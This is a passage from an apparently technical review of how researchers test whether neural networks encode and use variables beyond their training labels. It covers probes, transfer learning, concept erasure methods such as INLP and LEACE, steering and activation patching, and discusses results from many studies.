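Another experiment in the study shows that the depth probe depends on the direction it reads, but does not test whether the classifier uses depth to name objects. When Sanghavi removed this direction from the activations, the probe's error rose by 49 to 165 per cent, while removing random directions had almost no effect. A linear probe calculates w · h + b, where h is the representation and w is the direction it reads. Removing that direction makes w · h zero, so the probe outputs b for every patch, whatever the network encodes. Sanghavi argues that the gradual rise in error during partial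 removal answers the concern about circularity, but a linear probe's output will always change gradually in this test.

Newer self-supervised networks have raised the standard for comparison. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that, with only a linear layer, its depth estimates were better than those of any competitor. *ImageNet3D* (2024) found that DINOv2 was the best of the networks it tested for object pose, though the gaps between networks were much smaller than in earlier work.

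### Material, mass and stability

Evidence about other physical properties is less relevant to classifiers. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023) tested whether networks encode material, shadows and which objects support others. But it examined image generators, self-supervised networks and a network trained on captions, so its results don't show what training on category labels produces. Neither that study nor the studies of depth probed for mass.

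*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) reports physical structure in V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video network. Liu compared pairs of action categories chosen to differ in a property such as the angle of a person's grasp, but did not measure physical variables directly. Two actions that differ in grasp usually also differ in objects, settings and movements, so the study has a problem similar to the one in the comparison of two bowling videos.

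Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, ran the kind of test for stability that the bowling study lacked. They gave an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 pictures of stable and unstable block towers, everyday objects and people. They trained a linear classifier on one type of picture, then tested it on new pictures of that type and on the other two types. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

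| Pictures | Accuracy on new pictures of the same type (%) |
|---|---|
| Block towers | 60.1 |
| Objects | 75.0 |
| People | 71.4 |

When the probe was tested on a different type of picture, its accuracy fell to near chance. Results were similar for VGG-16. Pramod and colleagues concluded that the probes probably relied on cues specific to each type of picture, such as how far each block sits from the centre of the one below. If they had tested only on objects, the results could have suggested that the network represents stability.

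They used only ResNet-50's last layer, which contains its scores for the thousand ImageNet categories. An earlier layer might encode stability more generally, especially since Sanghavi found that depth was easier to decode before the last layer. Testing every layer of a trained and an untrained network on all three types of picture would show whether training on categories produces a representation of stability that applies to more than one kind of scene.

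## Using transfer learning as a second test

In transfer learning, developers reuse a network trained on one task, such as naming everyday objects, for another, such as recognising bird species from a few thousand labelled photographs. They keep the layers it has learned, replace its output layer and train on the new labels. If the result outperforms a network trained from random weights on only the new data, the original training helped with the new task. Such a gain can suggest that a classifier encodes more than its labels, but the strength of this evidence depends on whether the developers let the reused layers change.

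### Frozen layers and fine-tuning

If the developers freeze the reused layers and fit only a new linear output layer, they are training a linear probe. If the new layer classifies well, the new classes were already linearly decodable from the reused layers, and the result needs the same baselines as any other probe.

If the new training adjusts every layer, which is called fine-tuning, the finished network may encode the new variable only because the new labels taught it to. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and compared its representations before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.62 at the first layer and 0.05 at the last stage, so the late layers had changed almost completely. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) reports that when a network was fine-tuned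 on faces, units that respond to face-like patterns appeared early in the process, although the higher layers of the original network rarely contained anything like them.

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so a gain from it shows that the old weights were a good starting point for learning the variable, but the network may not have encoded it already. The lack of a gain is also weak evidence that the variable was missing, because a network trained from scratch can catch up if it has enough data. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), a network identified aircraft models with 88.8 per cent accuracy when trained from scratch and 89.0 per cent when fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. Those scores do not measure how much the ImageNet network had already encoded about aircraft.

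### Reusing ImageNet features

In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) tested frozen features on a wide range of tasks. They took 4,096 numbers per picture from OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier, and fitted linear classifiers to them. Accuracy on 67 kinds of indoor scene rose from 58.4 to 69.0 per cent when they added cropped and rotated training pictures and rescaled the features. The best earlier method that didn't use a convolutional network had reached 64.0 per cent. On 200 bird species, the same changes raised accuracy from 53.3 to 61.8 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for an earlier method that also used the positions of the birds' body parts.

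The scene results are better evidence than the bird results, because ImageNet's labels already include 59 kinds of bird. But Razavian and colleagues compared the features with earlier computer-vision methods, not with an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from learning to name objects.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured transfer layer by layer. They randomly split ImageNet's thousand classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then froze the first few layers of one network and trained new layers above them on the other half's classes. As a control, they froze a network's early layers and retrained the rest on the classes it had already learned.

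Cutting the network in the middle also reduced the control's accuracy, because the new upper layers could not relearn to work with the frozen lower ones. Without this control, the whole loss could easily have been blamed on features being too specialised for the original classes.

The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. When seven layers were frozen, only the linear output layer was new, so the test became a linear probe. Its accuracy was 8 percentage points below that of a network trained entirely on the new classes. When Yosinski and colleagues instead transferred between man-made and natural objects, the gap was 25 points. Late layers were evidently much more useful for classes that resembled the ones in training.

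Frozen layers with random weights did far worse, falling to near chance from the third layer on. Yosinski and colleagues report that training failed to converge on top of three random layers, so the low score does not show that those layers had lost the information. The result therefore need not conflict with the high probe scores that Hermann and Lampinen obtained from untrained networks.

The original labels can also be coarser than the new ones. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) grouped ImageNet's classes into 127 broader ones and trained AlexNet on those. They then classified each picture by matching it to the picture with the most similar representation. On fine classes outside the 127, accuracy was only about 15 per cent lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 classes. They did not train the network further, so this comes closer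 to showing encoding than a fine-tuning result would. However, the fine classes subdivide the training labels, as species subdivide families, so they were related to the original task.

Very coarse labels do not work as well. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reports an experiment with 11 classes, including "dog", which covered 118 breeds. Training on these labels alone separated the thousand original classes less well than training with no labels. But adding the 11 labels to the label-free method raised the score for retrieving a picture of the same fine class from 42.8 to 51.4 per cent.

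### Re-purposing a gender classifier

Song and Shmatikov used transfer to show that someone could turn a harmless classifier into one that invades privacy. For the image and text networks, they kept the trained convolutional layers, replaced the later layers with random ones, and fine-tuned the result to predict the sensitive attribute. They used between 2 and 10 per cent as much data as in the original dataset and compared the result with a network trained from scratch on the same small sample. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points:

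| Dataset and attribute | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, identity | 7.01 | 15.07 | 7.02 | 11.80 | 9.43 |
| Twitter, author | 12.99 | 10.87 | 10.51 | 9.57 | 7.30 |
| Yelp, author | 5.57 | 3.60 | 8.45 | 0.33 | 2.10 |
| UTKFace, race | 4.72 | 2.70 | 2.83 | 0.25 | 2.24 |
| Places365, type of scene | 4.42 | 2.14 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 2.86 |
| PIPA, same photo | 1.33 | 2.41 | 6.50 | 4.93 | 5.89 |
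| Health, age range | −0.57 | 0.22 | −1.21 | −0.99 | 0.35 |

The re-purposed networks outperformed those trained from scratch in 32 of the 35 comparisons, although Song and Shmatikov write that they "always" do. The three exceptions are all on the health records, where the gains were roughly zero.

The gains were largest for identity on FaceScrub and for authorship on Twitter. At 2 per cent, FaceScrub provides only two or three photographs of each person, so a gain of 7 points is useful to an attacker. But the jump from 7 to 15 points and back again suggests that the results vary a lot between runs, and the table has no margins of error, so a gain of 0.25 points for race could easily be luck.

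The two tests gave different results on the health records. The attack on the frozen network's representation identified patients' age range correctly twice as often as guessing, but reusing the network to predict age worked no better than training one from scratch on the records. Age was probably already easy to learn from the 112 yes-or-no entries in each record, which comparing the attack with guessing could not reveal.

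The gains on FaceScrub show that training on gender produced weights that help in learning identity. They don't show that the gender classifier already encoded identity, and the attack on the frozen network is better evidence for that claim. The re-purposed network had also trained on 10 to 50 times as many face photographs as the one trained from scratch, so it may have gained from seeing more faces, whatever their labels.

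### Gains without specific features

Pretrained weights can help even when nothing in the new task resembles the old one. Training usually goes faster when the weights in each layer are of a suitable size, and pretrained weights already are. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, separated this benefit from that of the features. For each layer of a ResNet-50, they drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights, which destroyed the learned filters but preserved their scale. They then trained the network to detect a diabetic eye disease from 10,000 photographs of retinas:

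| Starting weights | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 0.933 |
| Random weights at the ImageNet scale | 0.944 |
| ImageNet weights | 0.948 |

The scale of the weights alone produced almost three-quarters of the gain. With the full dataset of about 250,000 photographs, ImageNet weights added only 0.003. Smaller networks gained little from these weights even when trained on just 5,000 photographs, so part of the benefit seems to come from making a very large network easier to train.

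Neyshabur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by altering the new pictures instead of the old weights. They cut each picture into blocks and shuffled the blocks, which breaks up objects but keeps the pixel values. Networks that started from ImageNet weights still trained faster, even when the blocks were single pixels and no learned filter could have been useful. But for photographs and clip art, their advantage in final accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, so much of it must have come from features that the shuffling destroyed.

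The two studies do not rule out feature reuse, and later work has found more of it. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) reports that when transfer gives large benefits, the scale of the weights cannot explain most of them. The benefits are also larger where there is more evidence of feature reuse, particularly in transformers.

Even the reused features may have little to do with the original labels. Raghu and colleagues found that most of the reuse occurred in the lowest layers. When they replaced the first layer's ImageNet filters with Gabor filters, mathematically defined stripe patterns that detect edges at different angles, the network trained just as well. Gabor filters aren't learned from labelled objects, so their usefulness in a new task is not evidence that learning to name objects taught the network anything about that task.

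Weight scale probably explains little of the gender classifier's gain, because that network had only three convolutional layers and Raghu and colleagues found a weaker effect of scale in shallow networks. General features are a more plausible explanation. Song and Shmatikov found that the lower layers of networks trained on gender and on identity became very similar early in training. On FaceScrub the higher layers were similar too, which suggests that the two tasks also share more specific features. To separate these explanations, they could have trained a third network on the same photographs with an unrelated label, such as lighting direction, and re-purposed it in the same way. If it had gained as much, the gender labels would not have been responsible for the gain.

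### Class separation and transfer

A network can become better at its own task while its last layer becomes less useful for others. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each. They measured how tightly each network grouped pictures of the same class:

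class separation = 1 − d_within / d_total

Here d_within is the average distance between the representations of two pictures in the same class, and d_total is the same average over pictures from all classes. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Separation is close to 0 when representations within a class are as spread out as representations overall, and it is 1 when all representations within a class point in the same direction.

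They then fitted linear classifiers to the frozen last hidden layer for eight other datasets. The differences were especially large on Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. These are the results for five of the losses:

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Cars, frozen (%) | Cars, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
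| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class. Cosine softmax computes the scores from the angle between the representation and each class's weights, ignoring their lengths. Both improved accuracy on ImageNet but made car models harder to decode. Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the other datasets was −0.93.

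ImageNet has only ten broad classes of car, such as "sports car". To tell one sports car from another, a classifier needs differences within an ImageNet class, and greater class separation shrinks those differences. The exception among the eight datasets, a collection of cat and dog breeds, supports this explanation. Several losses with greater separation did slightly better than cross-entropy on it, and 25 of its 37 breeds are themselves ImageNet classes.

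The nine losses differ in many ways, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that separation was responsible. Kornblith and colleagues therefore varied only the temperature, a constant in cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6 per cent, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and frozen accuracy on cars fell from 45.1 to 25.7 per cent. Networks that are equally accurate on the target can therefore differ greatly in how decodable other variables are, as in the example of the two shape classifiers.

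The fine-tuned results don't show any of this. Squared error was 45 points worse than cross-entropy with frozen layers, but no worse after fine-tuning. Kornblith and colleagues found that the losses produced very similar representations through most of the network, with consistent differences only in about the last third. Fine-tuning changes those late layers substantially, so it can undo the loss function's effect on them. An earlier layer would probably also reveal more about car models than the last one did, so a researcher who probes only the last layer may be measuring the effect of the loss function.

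More recent work links poor transfer to neural collapse, in which a class's representations shrink towards a single point late in training. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained networks with a penalty against collapse in the main layers and placed two fixed layers after them to encourage it. In VGG17, a convolutional network, probes on eight new datasets averaged 41.9 per cent error before the fixed layers and 66.4 per cent after them.

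Their evidence that preventing collapse improves transfer is weaker. The method reduced VGG17's error from 49.5 to 41.9 per cent, but it also replaced the network's usual normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over a batch of pictures. When the network kept its usual normalisation and used the rest of the method, the error was 52.0 per cent. On a small transformer, the full method made almost no difference.

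### Comparisons with self-supervised networks

A self-supervised network trained on the same pictures would be a useful control for any of these experiments. If it encodes a non-target variable as well as the classifier does, the pictures and architecture are enough to explain the encoding, and the labels may not have contributed.

In 2016, Huh and colleagues wrote that no method without labels had yet beaten ImageNet labels for transfer. According to *DINOv3*, a single frozen self-supervised network now outperforms networks pretrained with labels or captions on many tasks, especially those that need information about each part of a picture. In *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026), the self-supervised DINOv2 was the most accurate of six frozen networks overall and had the shortest representation, 384 numbers per picture.

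Neither result isolates the effect of labels. The largest DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters, and both DINO networks learned from far larger collections than ImageNet. Differences in size and training data can also favour supervision. *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?* (2026) tested frozen networks on photographs of a thousand wine labels. SigLIP 2, which learned from pictures paired with text, identified 94.7 per cent, while a smaller self-supervised DINO network identified 34.1 per cent. Wine labels are largely text, so training with captions gave an obvious advantage that training on object categories might not.

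A comparison on pictures of zebrafish embryos is better matched, because the networks had the same ResNet-50 architecture. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) reports these accuracies for probes on the frozen networks:

| Training | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.5 | 88.3 |
| SwAV, self-supervised | 82.7 | 85.1 |

The self-supervised network scored higher than the supervised network with a linear probe but lower with a nonlinear probe. A researcher using only one kind of probe would have reached a misleadingly simple conclusion about which training method encodes more.

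Self-supervised networks also need an untrained baseline. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) compares seven ways of pretraining a network on sequences of measurements, such as electricity use. With a linear layer on the frozen network, random weights gave more accurate forecasts than pretrained ones in 40 of 49 comparisons. Comparing the seven methods only with one another would not have shown that most of them made forecasts worse.

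## Testing whether the network uses the variable

Network B, one of the two shape classifiers described earlier, encodes colour perfectly but gives it a weight of zero. Changing the colour number inside the network from +1 to −1 would leave its answer the same. Researchers test whether a real network uses a variable by altering the variable's representation, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output changes.

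Ravichander and colleagues showed that a network can encode something its task does not need. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in a random half of the strings. The c was useless for the task, but a nonlinear probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but encoded the c less.

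This experiment shows that the c was useless, but it doesn't show that the networks ignored it, since a network can respond to an irrelevant property. Adding a c to the input would show whether it changes the answer, but not whether the network relied on the particular representation of c that the probe found. Testing that requires intervening on the representation itself.

### Erasing the variable

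One kind of intervention removes the variable from the representation. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative null-space projection, or INLP. For a variable with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the variable. The probe reads a single direction, w.
2. Remove that direction from every representation by replacing h with h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.
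3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe beats always guessing the most common value.

The researcher then passes the altered representations through the rest of the network and measures how much its accuracy falls.

Repeating the erasure matters because several directions can carry the same variable. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing only one probe's direction does not test whether a network needs the variable. Deleting directions can also hurt performance regardless of what they encode, so the researcher should delete an equal number of random directions for comparison. In nine of the paper's ten tests, full erasure caused a relative performance loss of 0.78 to 0.98, while deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 0.04.

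Another control is to fit the eraser to shuffled labels. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) uses both controls on networks that analyse brain recordings. It counts a variable as used only if the variable can be decoded, erasing it reliably lowers accuracy after correction for the number of tests, and the drop is larger than when a random subspace is erased.

INLP can delete hundreds of directions. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest change that achieves the same aim. They proved that a linear probe cannot improve on a constant guess exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the variable. Their method makes these averages equal:

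r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

μ is the average representation. W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions that covary with the variable, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the part of h that a linear probe could use. For a variable with two values, it removes a single direction.

### Colour and shape again

Network B represents each image as (s, c), where s encodes shape (+1 for a square) and c encodes colour (+1 for red). If all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common, the average red image is (0, 1) and the average blue image is (0, −1), so LEACE sets c to 0 and leaves s unchanged. A colour probe's accuracy then drops from 100 to 50 per cent, while the probability the network gives the correct shape stays at 0.982. The test correctly indicates that the network does not use colour.

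Now suppose we fit LEACE to images in which 90 per cent of squares are red and 90 per cent of triangles are blue. The average red image is (0.8, 1) and the average blue image is (−0.8, −1), so the colour direction overlaps with shape. LEACE subtracts c × (0.8, 1) from each representation:

| Image | Share of images (%) | Before | After | Probability of correct shape after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 45 | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | 0.690 |
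| Blue square | 5 | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | 0.999 |
| Red triangle | 5 | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) | 0.999 |
| Blue triangle | 45 | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | 0.690 |

The network still gives colour no weight, but its average loss has risen from 0.018 to 0.334, so a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that it relies on colour. Deleting a random direction would not expose the mistake, because in a wide representation a random direction usually overlaps very little with shape. Fitting the eraser to images in which the variable is independent of the label avoids this problem.

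The colour information is also still there. Among squares, 0.2 now means red and 1.8 means blue. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each class. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender could be hidden across a set of biographies but recoverable among the nurses, so in each round they trained the probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

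Even across all the images, a rule that answers "red" for positive numbers would be right 90 per cent of the time, because shape still predicts colour. Equal averages prevent a linear probe from lowering its training loss, but a linear score can still be informative.

### What erasure leaves behind

When erasure has no effect, the network may still use the variable in a form the eraser missed. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent.

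*Refit the Probe* reports a case in which this made the test fail outright. The task was to judge whether a count is odd or even (parity). Removing 23 directions from one network left a new linear probe with 51.4 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50, but the network still solved the task. It must have kept the answer, or the means to compute it, in a nonlinear form.

Later layers can also make an erased variable readable again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports using LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent. After the next attention step, a linear probe could read the measure nearly as well as before the erasure. To counter such recovery, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to each layer in turn, fitting each eraser to representations that had already passed through the earlier erasers.

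A classifier retrained after erasure can find substitutes for the erased information, so its accuracy indicates whether a new classifier would need the variable, not whether the original one used it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from representations of people's biographies, which a classifier used to predict their professions. Its accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the gap between the sexes in how often it recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent, but the gap rose to 0.158. Kim and colleagues also retrained their disease classifiers after removing race in their chest X-ray study, so their results have the same limitation.

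### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to compare what a network encodes with what it uses. They studied BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words. They erased six grammatical properties from its 768-dimensional last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before erasure, it was right 94 per cent of the time.

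| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

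Probes could identify the starts and ends of phrases far more often than the 59 per cent achieved by guessing, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing coarse parts of speech reduced it by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for deleting random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used something in the erased directions.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than its 87-point drop suggests. INLP removed all but 30 of the layer's dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, as in its training, word accuracy was 4.7 per cent after both erasure and random deletion, so by their own rule that test gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

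The result for phrases also depended on the input. When the words were hidden, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random deletion. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it affected accuracy. They tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence about the general relationship, but the results for phrases alone show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the network uses the property.

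Belrose and colleagues repeated the test for coarse parts of speech, erasing them from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding them, and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11. The choice of erasure method therefore changed where BERT appeared to use parts of speech.

These methods work on any vectors, so the same controls apply to image classifiers. The findings about grammar and how much BERT uses it do not carry over, because BERT is trained to predict words of every kind. Ravichander and colleagues' result is closer to image classifiers, since they trained their networks on labels. It shows that a supervised network can encode a useless property, but not how often image classifiers encode properties without using them.

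### Shifting the representation

A researcher can also steer a variable, which means pushing it towards another value instead of erasing it. The researcher chooses a direction v, such as the difference between the average red and average blue representations, and replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. As a control, the researcher pushes h equally far in random directions. In network B, with v fitted to balanced images, steering along the colour direction would not affect the shape scores at any strength.

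*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applies this test to a network that recognises individual animals. Shifting the representation towards the opposite sex changed 24 per cent of the network's matches from an animal of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, while shifts in random directions changed under 4 per cent. This is good evidence that the sex direction affects the network's matches, but sex is not label-orthogonal here, because a label that names an individual animal also determines its sex.

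Steering can mislead if it creates representations that no real input would produce. In the animal study, stronger shifts had larger apparent effects but pushed nearly all the representations outside their normal range. At the strength that produced the 24 per cent figure, under 1 per cent of representations fell outside that range. Barez and colleagues also warn that steering can change several features at once, so a changed output does not establish how the network normally processes the variable.

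### Patching from a matched input

Activation patching, which the bowling study used, avoids some of these problems by copying in activations that the network produced for another real input. Ideally, the two inputs differ only in the variable. A useful control is to patch the same component from an input with the same value of the variable, which should have little effect. The bowling study had no such matched pair.

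Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested image classifiers on pictures of birds against land or water. They made a second version of each picture without the original background, then replaced the activations at the background's location with those from the second version. They measured the effect as

(original score − patched score) / (original score − score without the cue)

The scores are for the category the network originally chose. If removing the background lowers the score from 5 to 3 and the patch lowers it from 5 to 3.5, the result is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

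Patches in early layers reproduced most of the effect of removing the background. Patching the same location in late layers did much less, because the background's influence had spread to other parts of the representation. A failed patch may therefore mean the researcher patched the wrong place. Wang and Lu kept only pictures in which removing the cue substantially lowered the score, so their experiment does not measure how often classifiers use backgrounds. In the bird pictures, the background also correlates with the label.

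*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* points out that a successful patch can also be ambiguous, because the patched activations may carry the variable itself or only an intermediate signal needed to compute it. Patching only the subspace that a probe reads makes the test more specific.

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) intervened on a narrower set of features in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, and one common design adds a vector to each patch to mark its place in the grid. In four networks of this design, including a supervised ImageNet classifier, the researchers found about 20 features that tracked rows and columns. Moving these features between patches, without changing the picture, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points, more than matched controls did.

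Classification therefore depends heavily on the representation of each patch's position. But the design supplies this information directly, so the network did not have to learn it from the labels, and a patch's position is not the same as an object's position. In a different design that applies position information at every layer, Mannes and colleagues removed it from the first six layers and then restored it. By the last layer, the networks had rebuilt 50 to 71 per cent of the lost spatial structure. In such networks, intervening only on the early layers could make position seem less important than it is.

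### Subspaces for content and style

Interventions are easier to interpret when each variable has its own part of the representation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) looked for such parts in vision networks. It calculated z = Qh, where Q is a matrix, and divided z into a part for content (the objects and their layout), a part for style (texture, colours and artistic rendering) and a remainder.

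To train Q, they repainted 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles. Q had to place versions of the same photograph close together in the content part, and pictures in the same style close together in the style part. They compared three kinds of matrix and tested each on new photographs and styles. For every picture, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each part. The style ratio divides the share of same-style neighbours in the style part by the share in the content part, and the content ratio is the equivalent for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. These are the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer:

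| What Q can do | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotate the representation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Apply any well-behaved invertible linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 |

A linear map separated style from content, but no grouping of individual units did, so looking for "style units" would have missed this structure. The separation was much weaker in the ResNet family, where the style part was poor at finding pictures in the same style.

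The paper's abstract describes this as a separation under ablation, which means deleting one part and measuring the damage. But for vision networks, Saha and colleagues tested only which pictures were neighbours. They ran ablations on recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. Their score for each pair of tasks was the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 when they deleted groups of units and 0.47 when they deleted linear subspaces. The networks were trained on both tasks in each pair, so the result does not concern non-target variables. To find out whether an object classifier uses style, they would need to delete its style part and measure how well it still names objects, which they propose as future work.

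### Location in a cluttered picture

*Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann, 2021) tested directly whether a network uses label-orthogonal variables. Each picture contained one intact digit or item of clothing among fragments of seven others. The label was the intact object's category, one of 20. The researchers chose the object's location (one of four quadrants), orientation (30 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise) and scale (0.9 or 1.5 times the original size) at random, so none of these gave any information about the category.

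The network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and processed each picture in four passes. From the second pass, each layer also received signals from its own earlier activity and from the layers above. These recurrent signals multiplied the layer's normal response:

activity = ReLU(signal from below) × (1 + recurrent signals)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The feedback also reached the input, so the network could brighten or darken parts of the picture before processing it again. The researchers trained five copies, which named the object correctly in 81.2 per cent of new pictures, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance.

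Linear probes for location, orientation and scale became more accurate with each pass, averaging 65.2, 73.0, 82.5 and 84.9 per cent across the variables, layers and networks, where chance was 50. The clutter also visibly faded from the input. There was no untrained network for comparison, so these figures do not show how much training contributed. But the first pass had no feedback, so the later gain of about 20 points must have come from the recurrent signals.

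To test whether the network used this information, Thorat and colleagues made a copy of a picture with one variable changed, for example by moving the object from the top to the bottom. They ran the network on the copy and recorded the recurrent signals reaching one layer in one pass. They then substituted these signals while the network processed the original picture, so the feedback indicated the wrong location. As a control, they altered the original signals by the same overall amount but shuffled the change among the signal's elements. They scored each variable's importance as

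(accuracy with control − accuracy with wrong signal) / original accuracy

A score of 0.1 would mean that the wrong signal cost a tenth of the original accuracy more than the control did.

Wrong location signals to the input reduced accuracy more than the control in the third and fourth passes, when most of the clutter faded. In the convolutional layers, wrong signals about location, orientation, scale and category each reduced accuracy more than the control. None of them mattered in the fully connected layer's signals to itself, and deleting that connection did not lower accuracy. The network therefore used non-target information only in some places.

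The control is imperfect because shuffling destroys the spatial pattern of the change, which could make the change less harmful for reasons unrelated to location. Recurrent signals from a picture with the same location, orientation and scale but different clutter would be a better control. Moving the object also moves all the features that help identify it, so the experiment cannot fully separate the use of location from the use of those features.

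Results from two variants indicate when networks use these variables. In networks that added the recurrent signals instead of multiplying by them, probes could read the variables about as well as in the original networks, but the clutter did not fade and wrong signals to the input had no special effect. In networks trained on pictures without clutter, the variables were even easier to decode than in the original networks, but wrong signals did no particular harm at the input and very little in the other layers.

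## Does training merely leave in place what was already readable?

In the networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained to name shapes, colour could still be decoded after training, though usually less well than before. The simplest explanation is that the colour information came from the input rather than from training. Red and blue images already differ in their pixels, randomly initialised layers pass on much of that difference, and nothing in the loss forces the network to remove it.

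The last of these points follows from how training works. Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation h is

Wᵀ(p − y)

where W holds the last layer's weights, p is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the categories, and y is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. If the last layer gives some direction in h zero weight, the gradient along that direction is zero. Network B, the shape classifier that also encodes colour, is in this position. However long its training continued, the loss would never push the colour number up or down.

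A real network's last layer starts with random weights on colour, so colour adds noise to the network's scores. Training can reduce this noise by shrinking those weights or by weakening colour in the encoder's representation. Gradient descent does some of both, but the gradient that weakens colour in the encoder fades as the last layer's weights approach zero. We therefore expect training to weaken colour without erasing it.

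Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This can weaken the encoding of a variable that the loss alone would not affect, because nothing restores weights that do not help predict the label.

### Lazy and rich training

How much of the starting representation survives also depends on how far training moves the encoder. Researchers describe two extremes. In the lazy regime, the weights θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that a linear approximation describes the network's output f well:

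f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In the lazy regime, many tiny changes to the weights add up to a large change in the output, while the hidden layers stay almost the same. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) characterises this regime by a "vanishingly small change" in hidden representations. In the rich regime, the hidden layers learn new features that suit the task.

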